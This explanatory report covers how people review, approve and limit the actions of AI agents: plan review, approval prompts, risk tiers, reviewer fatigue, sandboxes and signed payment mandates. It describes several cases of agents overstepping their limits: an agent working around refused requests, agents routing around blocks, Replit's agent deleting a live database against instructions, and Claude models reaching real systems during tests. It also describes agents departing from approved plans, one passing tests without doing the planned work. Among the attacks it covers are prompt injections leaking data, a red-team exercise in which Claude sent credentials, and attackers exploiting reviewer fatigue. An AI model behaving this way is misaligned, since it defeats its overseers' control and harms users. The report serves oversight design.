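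Felder and colleagues then built Waypoint, a tool that shows which of a plan's assumptions the agent has checked against the code and lets the reviewer comment on any part. Sixteen developers each planned one new feature for a bookmark manager with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. With Waypoint, they asked for tests or other evidence 20 times, compared with 6 in the ordinary mode, and corrected or added required behavior 15 times, compared with 7. Reviewing and revising took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes in the ordinary mode.

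The developers were also more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan unsupervised, but they did not do significantly better on a three-question quiz about the project and the plan. This is worrying because confidence without understanding could make people supervise less. The researchers did not plant any dangerous steps, so the study cannot show whether Waypoint helps people catch more of them.

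Approving a plan, however carefully, does not ensure that the agent will follow it. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) calls a plan "only advisory and without enforcement". The model chooses each step based on everything in its context, and the plan may lose influence as error messages and file contents accumulate. The study analyzed 21,120 runs by coding agents, most of which were told to follow a plan such as finding a bug, reproducing it, fixing it and testing the fix. Agents sometimes skipped, reordered or added steps. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced these departures. The models were older or smaller than today's best, so current agents may depart from plans less often.

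Newer agents still depart from reviewed plans. Felder and colleagues had agents carry out all 32 plans from their study, then checked whether the agents had fulfilled the requests developers added during review. The agents fulfilled 31 of 33 requests in Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 in ordinary plans, but the comparison is rough because the two sets of requests differed in kind. Most of the unfulfilled requests in ordinary plans concerned tests or other checks. One agent working from an ordinary plan never made the planned changes to the web and mobile apps, yet its work passed all the researchers' tests of the required behavior.

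Some departures from a plan are useful. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) reports that agents drifted in 86% and 78% of runs on two sets of programming tasks, but also that some unplanned behavior in successful runs seemed productive. An agent that discovers a mistake in its plan should change course, but the user hasn't approved the change. Felder and colleagues would therefore require new approval when a plan's scope, assumptions or supporting evidence change.

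### Showing what an action completes

A reviewer can read an approval prompt carefully and still miss a danger that lies in earlier steps. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note containing a prompt injection and copies the individual invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks to email report.csv to the auditor.

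The user has allowed email, the auditor is the right recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

Hossain and colleagues propose consequence-oriented approval, in which the prompt shows what an action would bring about in combination with earlier ones. Their software records what the agent actually does, without relying on the agent's own account, and tracks what each file came from. If the agent makes a file *z* from inputs *x* and *y*, the recorded ancestry *L* follows this rule:

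*L*(*z*) ⊇ *L*(*x*) ∪ *L*(*y*)

A new file inherits the ancestry of everything that went into it, so the invoice rows stay in the ancestry of report.csv even if the agent renames or copies the file. The rule is conservative because a file can inherit an ancestor without containing any of its data.

The approval prompt shows the user's original instruction word for word, along with the exact file and recipient. It also explains that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would email it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the records behind this explanation.

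Hossain and colleagues tested the idea on 80 volunteers. Each saw one of four kinds of prompt and judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Catch rate | False block rate | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
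| The user's instruction and a full log as well | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organizing the same facts around the consequence added about 8 percentage points to the catch rate, but with only 20 people per group, the true effect could be zero. It also made no difference when the violation depended on several linked steps; reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they saw the log or the consequence prompt.

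Half of the requests were bad, so the study does not show how well people would review when bad requests are rare. If the better prompt were used for every request, a reviewer handling 200 a day would spend nearly two hours on them and wrongly refuse about 28.

The volunteers saw correct statements, but a real product would depend on software to produce them. In a separate test, the software flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed 7 and reported that it had too little evidence to judge the other 6. It also raised 5 false alarms in 120 harmless cases. With incomplete records, it flagged 51 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, compared with 69 when the records were complete. A confident but wrong statement could mislead a reviewer, and Hossain and colleagues have not yet tested whether reviewers would notice such errors.

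If software can detect that an action breaks an instruction, there is little reason to ask a person. When Hossain and colleagues had software block these actions, along with any it could not judge, one agent carried out forbidden actions in 6 of 120 attacks instead of 52. They suggest sending the uncertain cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing, which seems a better use of human attention.

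### Letting the reviewer edit or refuse more precisely

A reviewer who can only approve or reject a nearly correct action must either accept the error or wait for another attempt. Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, also lets the reviewer correct the action. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* illustrates both kinds of review with an agent that books time off.

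In the first tier, user confirmation, an employee sees a request for three days off and chooses "Confirm" or "Reject". In the second, return of control, the agent sends the proposed action to the company's application, which can show it as a form. An employee who notices that the leave starts on a Sunday can change the date before submitting the form. According to AWS, the application can also run its own checks, change the values or reject the action.

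Editing creates a new risk because the agent checks the request before the employee changes it. For example, the agent might confirm that an employee with five days off left can take three, and the employee might then change the three to 100. The application has to catch this because the agent will not check again.

AWS reports no test of whether editing helps people catch mistakes. The developers who used Waypoint left 56 comments but edited the plan's text directly only twice. This may mean that people prefer to tell an agent what is wrong, at least in a long document, which is much harder to fix than a date on a form.

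Refusals can also be unclear. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that an agent, after having several requests refused, stopped asking and carried on another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend separate options for refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, an agent told "Do not open my password file" is still free to look for the password elsewhere, unless it is also told "do not do anything that needs my password."

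### Rewriting a poor prompt

In the invoice case, a poor prompt might read:

> Allow the agent to send an email with report.csv attached? Yes / No / Always allow

A better one could combine several of these ideas (the number of rows is invented):

> You asked the agent to send the auditor "summary totals only".
>
> It wants to email the auditor report.csv, which contains 412 individual invoice rows. See where they came from.
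>
> You cannot undo this after sending.
>
> Send / Change the attachment / Refuse this email / Never share individual invoice rows

The warning about undoing follows a recommendation from Salerno and colleagues, who found that practitioners care whether they can reverse an action as well as what type it is. The new prompt leaves out "Always allow" because approving this attachment is no reason to approve the next.

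### Which remedies people have tested

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems for setting agents' permissions and compared them with five commercial agents. It found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control, particularly between the academic and commercial systems. The evidence for ways to improve human review is also uneven.

| Remedy | Tests on people | What is still unknown |
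|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Yes, for choices about meals | Whether it works at approval gates without driving users to bypass them |
| Doing the work by hand at times | Yes, in a flight simulator | Whether it helps people who supervise agents |
| Structured plans | Yes, with 16 developers | Whether reviewers catch more dangerous plans |
| Consequence-oriented prompts | Yes, with 80 volunteers | Whether they help when danger is rare or the prompt is wrong |
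| Editable actions | None reported by AWS | Whether people catch more errors |
| Separate options for refusing an action or an approach | Proposed after interviews and a survey | Whether people choose the right option and agents obey it |
| Tracking reviewers' questions and agents' writing style | New proposals by Mitchell and colleagues | Whether either measure detects fatigue |

Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several remedies, but they have not tested a combination. An employer could test one by randomly assigning reviewers to the old or new process for a few months and planting the same canaries in both.

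## Choosing which actions a person must approve

A company can also improve human review by requiring it for fewer actions. Under selective approval, the agent runs low-risk actions without asking, cannot take the most dangerous ones at all, and needs a person's permission for the rest. Both Muse and Singapore's framework take this approach. The difficulty is deciding which group each action belongs in.

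### Forbid, allow or ask

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes software that checks each action an agent proposes before it runs. The software first blocks any action on a list of forbidden actions, then lets any action on a list of allowed actions run. It sends the rest to a person for approval.

The software needs to check the list of forbidden actions before the list of allowed ones, because an action can fall under both. Suppose a user lets an agent change any file in a project folder but forbids it to delete the backups stored there. If the software checked the allowed list first, the agent could delete the backups. Actions on neither list go to a person, so the reviewer sees the ones nobody anticipated, where human judgment is hardest to replace.

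Huang and Zhou sort actions by whether someone can reverse them and how much damage they could do. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, a 2026 paper on insuring agents, scores irreversibility from 0 to 1. Reading gets 0, recoverable deletion 0.70, sending an email 0.80, and permanent deletion 1. Companies are supposed to adjust the scores to their own backups, so the same deletion can be low-risk in one company and high-risk in another.

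*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) combines reversibility and damage in a single score for agents that repair failing computer systems:

score = 1 − (*B* / *B*max) × (1 − *r*)

*B* measures how much of the system the action could affect, *B*max is the largest *B* among the repairs being considered, and *r* runs from 0 to 1 according to how easily someone can undo the action. An action that scores at least 0.6 runs automatically, and any other needs a person's approval. Suppose two repairs would each affect half as much of the system as the largest one. Restoring an earlier configuration (*r* = 0.90) scores 0.95 and runs, while restarting a service (*r* = 0.10) scores 0.55 and needs approval. A weakness is that the score is relative, so the restart would score 0.55 whether it affected one server and the largest repair affected two, or it affected 1,000 and the largest affected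 2,000.

Some harms are both irreversible and too large to accept. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that an agent should not have permission to take actions that cause such harms, or that these actions should go through a separate process with its own authorization. Anthropic applies a similar idea to sending code or passwords outside a company. Claude Code's automated reviewer is designed never to approve this, so a user who wants to do it must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

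*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds an option between letting the agent act freely and requiring approval, in which the agent notifies the user and leaves perhaps 30 seconds to cancel. This doesn't hold up the work, but a user in a meeting will miss the notice, so the option suits only actions where the user could accept a mistake.

The table below sorts some everyday actions this way. Many of the examples come from *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 4,939 website actions that trained annotators labeled by risk, and from *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), which grades email, calendar and file actions. A company could reasonably sort some of these actions differently.

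| Tier | Everyday actions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Using a site's search bar; looking up calendar events; typing a review without posting it | Changes nothing that lasts |
| Allow and notify | Adding an item to a cart; renaming one of the user's own files; saving a draft email | Easy to undo and affects only the user |
| Ask | Emailing a customer; sharing a file with an outsider; posting a public review; paying a deposit | Affects money or other people and is hard to take back |
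| Forbid | Sending passwords to an outside site; wiping the only backup | Could do more damage than anyone could repair |

Sorting actions can greatly reduce the number a person must approve. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and only 720 would have interrupted a person under manual approval. At 30 seconds each, reviewing those 720 would take 6 hours, compared with 83 hours for all 10,000. But an automated reviewer refused only 7 of the 720. If its judgment was about right, a person would still have seen about 102 harmless requests for every dangerous one, enough to form a habit of approving.

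### When asking is worth the cost

The test of whether approval pays for itself also works for a single action. Suppose a company would otherwise let the action run. Let *p* be the chance that it does harm, *L* the loss if it does, *d* the reviewer's catch rate and *c* the cost of asking. (The letters *d* and *c* had other meanings in the earlier formulas.)

- Letting the action run costs *pL* on average.
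- Asking costs *c*, plus *p*(1 − *d*)*L* for the harm that the reviewer misses.

Asking is cheaper if *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* is less than *pL*, which simplifies to:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

For example, an action might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10,000 loss, which averages $10 each time it runs. Reviewing it takes 30 seconds of a person's time at $100 an hour, or $0.83. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. At that rate, asking prevents an average of $1.70 in losses, more than the review costs. After 50 or more prompts, they blocked only about 5%. Asking then prevents an average of $0.50, so fatigue has made the review cost more than it saves, even though the action is as risky as before.

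Each request may also make the reviewer worse at judging later ones. If a request lowers the catch rate by *k*, and the later requests carry a combined expected loss of *S*, the rule becomes:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + *k* × *S*

If the testers' catch rate fell evenly from 17% to 5% over 50 requests, each request lowered it by 0.24 percentage points. With 40 similar requests still to come, *S* is $400, and asking now adds $0.96 to the cost of later mistakes. The full cost of $1.79 exceeds the $1.70 benefit, so the request isn't worth making even to a fresh reviewer.

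This probably overstates the cost, because fatigue may not explain the whole drop. Companies also rarely know *p* precisely. The rule may be more useful for ranking requests, so that the reviewer sees those with the highest *p* × *L* while still alert.

If the company would otherwise forbid the action, it should compare the action's value with the harm the reviewer would miss. Suppose the possible loss is $5 million and the other numbers stay the same. A reviewer with a 17% catch rate would let through an average loss of $4,150 per action, so the company should forbid any such action worth less than that. This reasoning could justify OpenAI's decision to bar Operator from trading stocks instead of asking the user to approve each trade.

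### A model of a tiring reviewer

*Oversight Has a Capacity* uses a simulation to estimate how many actions a company should send to a reviewer who gets tired. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of *C* requests. Each further request lowers the catch rate by 2 percentage points, until it reaches 20%:

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

Here *n* is the number of requests so far. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action through the 25th request, half of them at the 50th, and a fifth from the 65th onward.

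The data are 125 coding-agent actions, deliberately weighted toward difficult cases. The paper's author labeled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. Fixed rules or a language model gave each action a risk score, and the reviewer saw every action that scored above a threshold.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the reviewer sees everything |
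|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the reviewer sees too few actions, dangerous ones run without review. If the reviewer sees too many, fatigue lets more of them through.

An attacker could exploit a reviewer's fatigue by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. In a simulation with a capacity of 25, one policy sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, and the malicious action got through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. Under a policy that sent 26%, the reviewer always caught it until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions.

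The paper states that it did not study people. Its result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and it recommends a human study to measure how quickly they do. The "reviewers" behind its kappa of 0.52 were a language model playing cautious, pragmatic and strict roles, so that figure is weak evidence of how much people disagree.

The 64% figure is not a sensible target for a real company. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect, and two-thirds of the 125 actions counted as dangerous. Anthropic's testers caught only 17% even early in a session. Too many requests can plausibly reduce safety, given how the testers' catch rate fell, although fewer requests did not help in Yan's short study.

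### When to check during a long task

Some mistakes do no damage outside the task but spoil the work that follows. If a user checks only at the end, the agent may have to redo nearly everything, but checking every step is tedious. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI 2026, proposes a model for choosing when users should check.

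They first watched eight people use agents and found a common pattern. The user checks the result, looks back for the first wrong step, corrects it, and waits for the agent to redo the work from there. The model estimates how long each part of this process will take. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that 10 in a row are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Longer gaps between checks save checking time but make an error more likely and leave more steps to search and redo. The model works backward from the last step to find the checkpoints that minimize the expected total time.

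Zhou and colleagues tested this on 48 people who supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the model's checkpoints, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when people checked only at the end. Most of the benefit came from tasks where the error occurred early. When it occurred late, the checkpoints made the task about 4.5% longer. Thirty-nine of the 48 people preferred the checkpoints.

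The study did not include a group that approved every step, so it can't show how much time selective checking saves compared with mandatory approval. It also assumed that agents got 87.5% to 93% of steps right. More reliable agents would need fewer checks.

A more serious limitation is that the model counts only time. It treats a payment to the wrong person as a loss of the seconds needed to redo it, though the money may be gone. The model is therefore better suited to scheduling checks on unfinished work than to deciding whether an agent needs approval to send an email. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work explore mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

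### How sorting goes wrong

Software can misjudge an action's risk. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", which usually deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program. What the command deletes depends on instructions in another file. In one of the paper's two example projects, it deletes only the temporary files, and in the other it deletes the source code and the project's history. Software that reads only the command has to put both cases in the same tier.

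Agents don't reliably decide when their own actions are risky. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents on website tasks in which a fact about the person involved should have stopped them from confirming an action. When asked just before confirming, the agents chose to stop in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks if the fact was on the current page, but in only 2% to 14% if they had read it earlier in an email. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that carried out mass deletions or attempted bank transfers without asking for confirmation.

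A separate model can decide which actions need approval, but the reviewer never sees the dangerous actions it misses. In 2025, Zheng and colleagues found that leading models recognized fewer than 60% of high-risk website actions, while a small model trained for the job recognized 76%. Today's models probably do better.

Categories can also be too coarse. "Delete files" covers both clearing one week's temporary files and emptying a whole drive, so *Do I Need the Cloud?* grades each action by its details as well as the tool involved. In a subtler example from OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may both be permitted, so a rule that allows payments to approved vendors up to a set amount could allow the renewal, even though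 it is a new contract that nobody asked the agent to sign.

More detailed categories would catch it, but Huang and Zhou point out that very detailed ones become a burden to maintain. Permissions also tend to grow. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products and found that "always allow" clicks steadily widen what an agent may do, with no systematic way to narrow it again. Permissions that expire would help limit this growth.

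Harm can also build up from steps that each look harmless. If a company lets an agent make purchases under $50 without asking, the agent could spend $8,000 in 200 purchases of $40. A limit on the running total would catch that, but other combinations are harder to see. Reading a customer's file and emailing a supplier may each be routine, but together they can leak the customer's data. The consequence-oriented prompts that Hossain and colleagues tested can show a reviewer this connection, but only if the sorting software sends the email for approval.

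### Meta's Rule of Two

Some dangerous combinations are easier to spot by looking at everything an agent can do in a session. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test. In any one session, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these three properties:

- it processes untrustworthy material, such as web pages or email from strangers;
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data;
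- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Suppose a spam email contains a prompt injection that tells an agent to forward the user's private messages to the attacker. The attack works only if the agent has all three properties, because it has to read the spam, access the private messages and send them out. If the agent reads email only from trusted senders, the injection is much less likely to reach it. If it can't send anything to strangers, the messages stay private.

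Some tasks need all three, and for these Meta requires supervision through human approval or another reliable check. Its example is a travel assistant that searches the web, knows the user's private details and makes bookings. A person confirms each reservation or payment, and the assistant may open only web addresses from trusted sources. An agent's access can also change partway through a session. For example, it could research a topic online and then lose its outside connection before opening the company's internal files.

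The rule is attractive because nobody has to estimate the chance of harm or the size of the loss. But it covers only prompt injection. An agent that reads only trusted files can satisfy the rule and still delete a database by mistake. Meta lists agent mistakes among the threats that the rule does not address.

The rule also does little to reduce approvals for users of personal agents. An agent that reads and replies to a person's email has all three properties, so its user must still approve messages. Meta warns that users may confirm blindly, and says some popular uses, such as agents that work in the background, will be difficult to fit into the rule.

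### Who decides what is risky?

Critics can object that tiers let companies define their own risks. OpenAI's guide leaves each business to decide when its agents need approval. A business that profits from fewer interruptions has a reason to call an action low-risk, especially if someone else would bear the loss.

Under the rule for asking, this could happen without any dishonesty. Suppose a mistake would cost a customer $10,000, but the company expects to pay only $500 of that. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm and a 17% catch rate, asking is worth about $0.09 to the company, far less than the $0.83 it costs. If the company counted the customer's whole loss, asking would be worth $1.70, more than it costs.

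Standard scoring systems may not prevent this. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has companies score their own agents on 12 dimensions, including reversibility and the scale of potential harm. An agent gets the lowest-risk rating for autonomy if a person must approve every action. A company could therefore improve an agent's score by adding approval prompts, even if nobody reads them.

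Defenders of risk tiers can reply that somebody has to define risk under any system. Even requiring approval for every action is a choice, and reviewers may soon stop reading the requests. Legislators can't list every dangerous command, but they can require human review of particular decisions, as California does for some dismissals, and let companies sort the remaining actions into tiers. Making companies pay for the harm their agents cause would also give them a reason to count the customer's whole loss. Written tiers also give outsiders something more specific to criticize than a general promise of human oversight.

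This reply is convincing only if someone independent checks the tiers, and the regular audits that Singapore's authority, IMDA, recommends are voluntary.

An auditor could start with a random sample of the actions that a company let run without approval. If 1,000 sampled actions were all harmless, the true rate of harm would probably be below 0.3%. But it could still be above about 0.05%, the point at which asking for approval becomes worthwhile if the possible loss is $10,000 and the catch rate is 17%. To rule that out, the auditor would need a sample of about 6,000 actions, all harmless. Checking them at 30 seconds each would take about 50 hours, which a large company could easily spare.

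## Limiting in advance what an agent can do

Even with well-chosen risk tiers, a person has to approve or reject every action in the "ask" tier. A boundary replaces many of these decisions with one made in advance about which files, websites, accounts and sums of money an agent can use. Software then checks every action against the boundary. The agent can work inside it without stopping for approval, but any action outside it fails or goes to a person, however reasonable the action looks.

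Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, contrasts this approach with supervising an agent's behavior. A limit set in advance works regardless of why the agent goes wrong, whether because of a careless user, a mistake by the model or a prompt injection. For example, the agent can't leak a password that never enters its workspace.

This partly answers the objection that developers can build limits only against failures they have anticipated. Developers can limit an agent without anticipating the cause of a failure, but they still have to work out what the agent could do with everything they let it access, which has proved difficult.

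### Sandboxes

Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files but change only those in its project folder. A separate program outside the sandbox handles every network connection. It allows connections to approved sites and prompts the user for approval before allowing any others.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why the sandbox must limit both network access and file changes. An agent diverted by a prompt injection could send the user's private keys to an attacker if the network were open. If the agent could change any file, it could break out of the sandbox and gain network access.

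The limits also apply to any program that a command starts. If "python3 setup.py" runs a script that tries to delete files elsewhere on the computer, the deletion fails even if nobody has read the script.

In October 2025 Anthropic reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. For a reviewer with 200 requests a day, that would leave 32, which at 15 seconds each would take 8 minutes instead of 50. Anthropic did not report how many dangerous actions the sandbox stopped or let through.

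Anthropic warns that the built-in sandbox restricts only the commands an agent runs in the shell, the text interface for controlling a computer. The agent's file-editing tools and its connections to other software still run directly on the user's machine. To restrict those too, the user has to run all of Claude Code inside a container or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own files). Even then, the agent can leak whatever it can read if it has network access, and it can damage the project if it has permission to change it.

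Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Most office workers can't judge a shell command as a programmer might, so asking them to approve one would protect very little. Instead, the user chooses a folder to share and decides whether the agent can only read its files, edit them, or both edit and delete them. The agent's code can't reach any other files on the computer.

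### Narrow permissions and temporary credentials

A sandbox limits where an agent can act, and least privilege limits what it can do there. An agent that answers questions about sales needs to read the sales database but not to change it. With read-only access, it can still give a wrong answer, but it can't erase the records.

The agent's credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, should be just as narrow. In the web version of Claude Code, the real GitHub credentials never enter the sandbox. The agent gets a substitute that works only with a checking program outside the sandbox. When the agent tries to upload code, this program verifies the substitute and checks that the upload is going to the permitted branch (a separate line of work on the project). If both checks pass, it attaches the real credential and forwards the request.

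Claude Cowork gives each session its own token with reduced permissions. Anthropic says this token can be revoked without affecting the user's own access. Separate credentials also help with accountability, because they show which agent acted. If a credential expires after an hour, anyone who steals it has at most an hour to use it.

### Rules in code and rules in prompts

Many users write rules for their agents in plain language, such as "never touch the live database". AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises companies not to rely on such instructions for security, because a prompt injection can override them. AWS recommends fixed controls outside the agent that determine which tools the agent can use and what it can do with them.

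Wang and colleagues make the same point about the instruction files that coding agents read at the start of a session. The agent interprets the rules in these files with the same model that an attacker may have misled, so they compare relying on them to "asking the agent to promise to behave". A rule in code that permits reading only the project folder works the same way every time.

Rules in code are harder to write. Wang and colleagues cite a system that uses a language model to generate them and produced only about 71% of the rules it needed. The missing rules would have left gaps that the user might not notice. Wang and colleagues suggest that people write rules in plain language, have software translate them into code, and then check the translation.

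An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why fixed controls matter. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that looked routine but included sending the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts with the same instructions. It had little reason to be suspicious, since the instructions came from its own user. An approval prompt might not have helped much, because the employee already believed the task was legitimate. A rule that kept the agent away from the credentials or blocked the outside address would have prevented the theft regardless of what the employee or Claude believed.

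### Amazon's three layers

Amazon limits its own agents in three ways, according to The Next Web. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of privileges, and software generates narrower permissions for each task based on what the user wants done.

Let *F* be the set of forbidden actions, *M* the agent's maximum privileges and *T* the permissions for the current task. The agent can then take only the actions in:

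(*T* ∩ *M*) \ *F*

An action has to be in both *T* and *M*, and not in *F*. Suppose an agent that maintains a customer database has the task of upgrading it, and the software that generates the agent's permissions makes two mistakes.

| Action | Permitted for this task | Within the agent's maximum | Forbidden | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install the upgrade | Yes | Yes | No | Runs |
| Change a customer's address | No | Yes | No | Blocked |
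| Read payroll records | Yes, by mistake | No | No | Blocked |
| Delete the database | Yes, by mistake | Yes | Yes | Blocked |

The outer layers catch both mistakes in this invented case. But if the software had mistakenly let the agent change customers' addresses, nothing would have stopped the agent, because that action is within its maximum permissions and isn't forbidden. The task layer is the most precise of the three but also the easiest to get wrong, because software has to work out what the user meant.

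AWS offers tools for the first two layers. One prohibits actions across a whole organization, and another caps what an agent can do even if someone later loosens its task permissions. AWS also recommends comparing each agent's permissions with its activity logs and removing those it doesn't use. However, a permission that is rarely used, such as one for restoring backups once a year, may appear unnecessary when it is still needed.

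Amazon's agents sometimes respond to a block by trying another route. Brandwine told The Register that they behave much better when the system also explains why it blocked them, for example because the action would disrupt a live service. The explanation makes an agent less likely to try other routes, but the block still has to cover them. The Next Web concludes that none of Amazon's layers is foolproof.

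### One purchase under a signed mandate

Payments suit this approach because people can state many of the limits as numbers. In September 2025, Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for purchases by agents. On 28 April 2026, it released a version that lets an agent buy something while the user is away, and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. The Alliance is using AP2 and a similar contribution from Mastercard to develop standards for agents' payments (FIDO Alliance, 2026).

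AP2 relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorized. The sample data in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* and *Payment Mandate* describe the purchase of a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers. The agent drafts the limits, and a screen that no language model controls shows them to the user, who confirms them with a check such as a fingerprint scan. This produces two signed mandates, one for what the agent can buy and one for how it can pay. Both name the agent's own cryptographic key, so nobody else can use them.

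The user can now leave. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a record of the cart's contents and price. The agent then signs its own mandates for that exact cart and submits them with the user's mandates.

| Limit | What the user authorized | What the agent submitted | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | One pair of the gold sneakers | One pair, women's size 9 | The shop |
| Seller | One named shop | The same shop | The shop and the credential provider |
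| Price | Up to $200 | $199 | The credential provider |
| Time | One hour | Within 20 seconds | The shop and the credential provider |

Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the credential provider, which is the company that supplies the means of payment, such as a digital wallet, must check the signatures and limits before it releases a payment token. If a card network is involved, it must check them too. The shop checks that the agent's mandate matches the cart it signed, and its payment processor checks that the token is for that cart. Ordinary code must make all these checks, even if the shop uses an AI agent to talk to customers.

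Suppose the price rises to $205 before the agent checks out. The credential provider's check fails, so the provider returns an error instead of a token. The agent can't raise the limit, because it can't produce the user's authorization. AP2's *Flow Examples* describes another possibility, in which the shop or the credential provider brings the user back to approve the exact purchase, so the approval gate remains only for exceptions.

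A mandate for repeated purchases can also limit their number, frequency and total cost. With a budget of $1,000, an agent could make 25 purchases of $40. Whoever checks the mandates would need to keep a running total to refuse the 26th.

AP2 is designed to limit the worst outcome, on the assumption that developers can't prevent prompt injection and that every agent is a potential attacker. An attacker who took over the sneaker agent could make it pay $200 for sneakers on sale elsewhere for $150, but couldn't make it buy a television or pay a stranger.

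Broader requests leave more room for harm. One of AP2's examples is a request to buy two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can easily check the price, but checking "close to the main stage" would require a list of acceptable seats or a new kind of limit. Without either, an agent could spend $1,000 on seats at the back and stay within its budget.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of the protocol, reaches a similar conclusion. Valid signatures show that nobody altered the mandate, but the purchase may still not be what the user wanted, because someone may have misled the agent before it drafted the limits or filled the cart. The user therefore still has to read what they sign, but only once, before the agent starts, which should be easier than judging every purchase. Nobody has shown how well people do this.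 Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2, so they built their own test system.

### Why permissions tend to grow

Limits on what an agent can reach are already common. Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 agent systems in a paper published in May 2026 and found that 16 let people configure such limits, compared with 15 that ask for approval while the agent works. Only two, Cursor and OpenClaw, supported reducing an agent's permissions after granting them.

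Permissions probably grow because one that is too narrow stops the agent, which gives the user an immediate reason to widen it, while one that is too broad gives nobody a reason to change it until something goes wrong. A user who clicks "always allow" once a week and never revokes one will have granted 52 permissions after a year, although the agent's next task may need only five.

Wang and colleagues give the example of an accident in July 2025 at Replit, a company whose agent builds software from plain-language requests. The investor Jason Lemkin was using the agent to develop an app when it deleted the app's live database. They attribute the deletion to a sandbox configured so broadly that the agent could change live resources during development work.

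Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes without his permission, but he gave that instruction in a conversation, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data. He later recovered the data, and Replit announced that it would automatically separate development databases from live ones. With that separation, an agent that ignored the same instruction could have destroyed only test data.

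Wang and colleagues present the accident as a case of permissions expanding over time. Their explanation shows that the permissions were too broad, but not that they had ever been narrower, so the accident is better evidence that broad defaults are dangerous than that users gradually widen permissions.

Wang and colleagues propose that agent products let users withdraw access partway through a session, and warn them when repeated "always allow" clicks have added up to a much broader permission. These features could make it easier for users to keep permissions under control. AP2 instead recommends that a mandate last only as long as the agent needs to finish its task.

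### When the boundary was missing

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three, and a September assessment added a fourth, from January. In each test, a model had to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and find hidden information. A misconfiguration had left the internet connection open, although the prompt described the model's environment as a simulation with no internet access.

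Anthropic attributes the first three incidents to a misunderstanding with the outside company that built the tests. Neither company knew about the open connection until Anthropic searched for such cases in July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. The two affected organizations Anthropic had reached by the end of that month had not noticed anything either.

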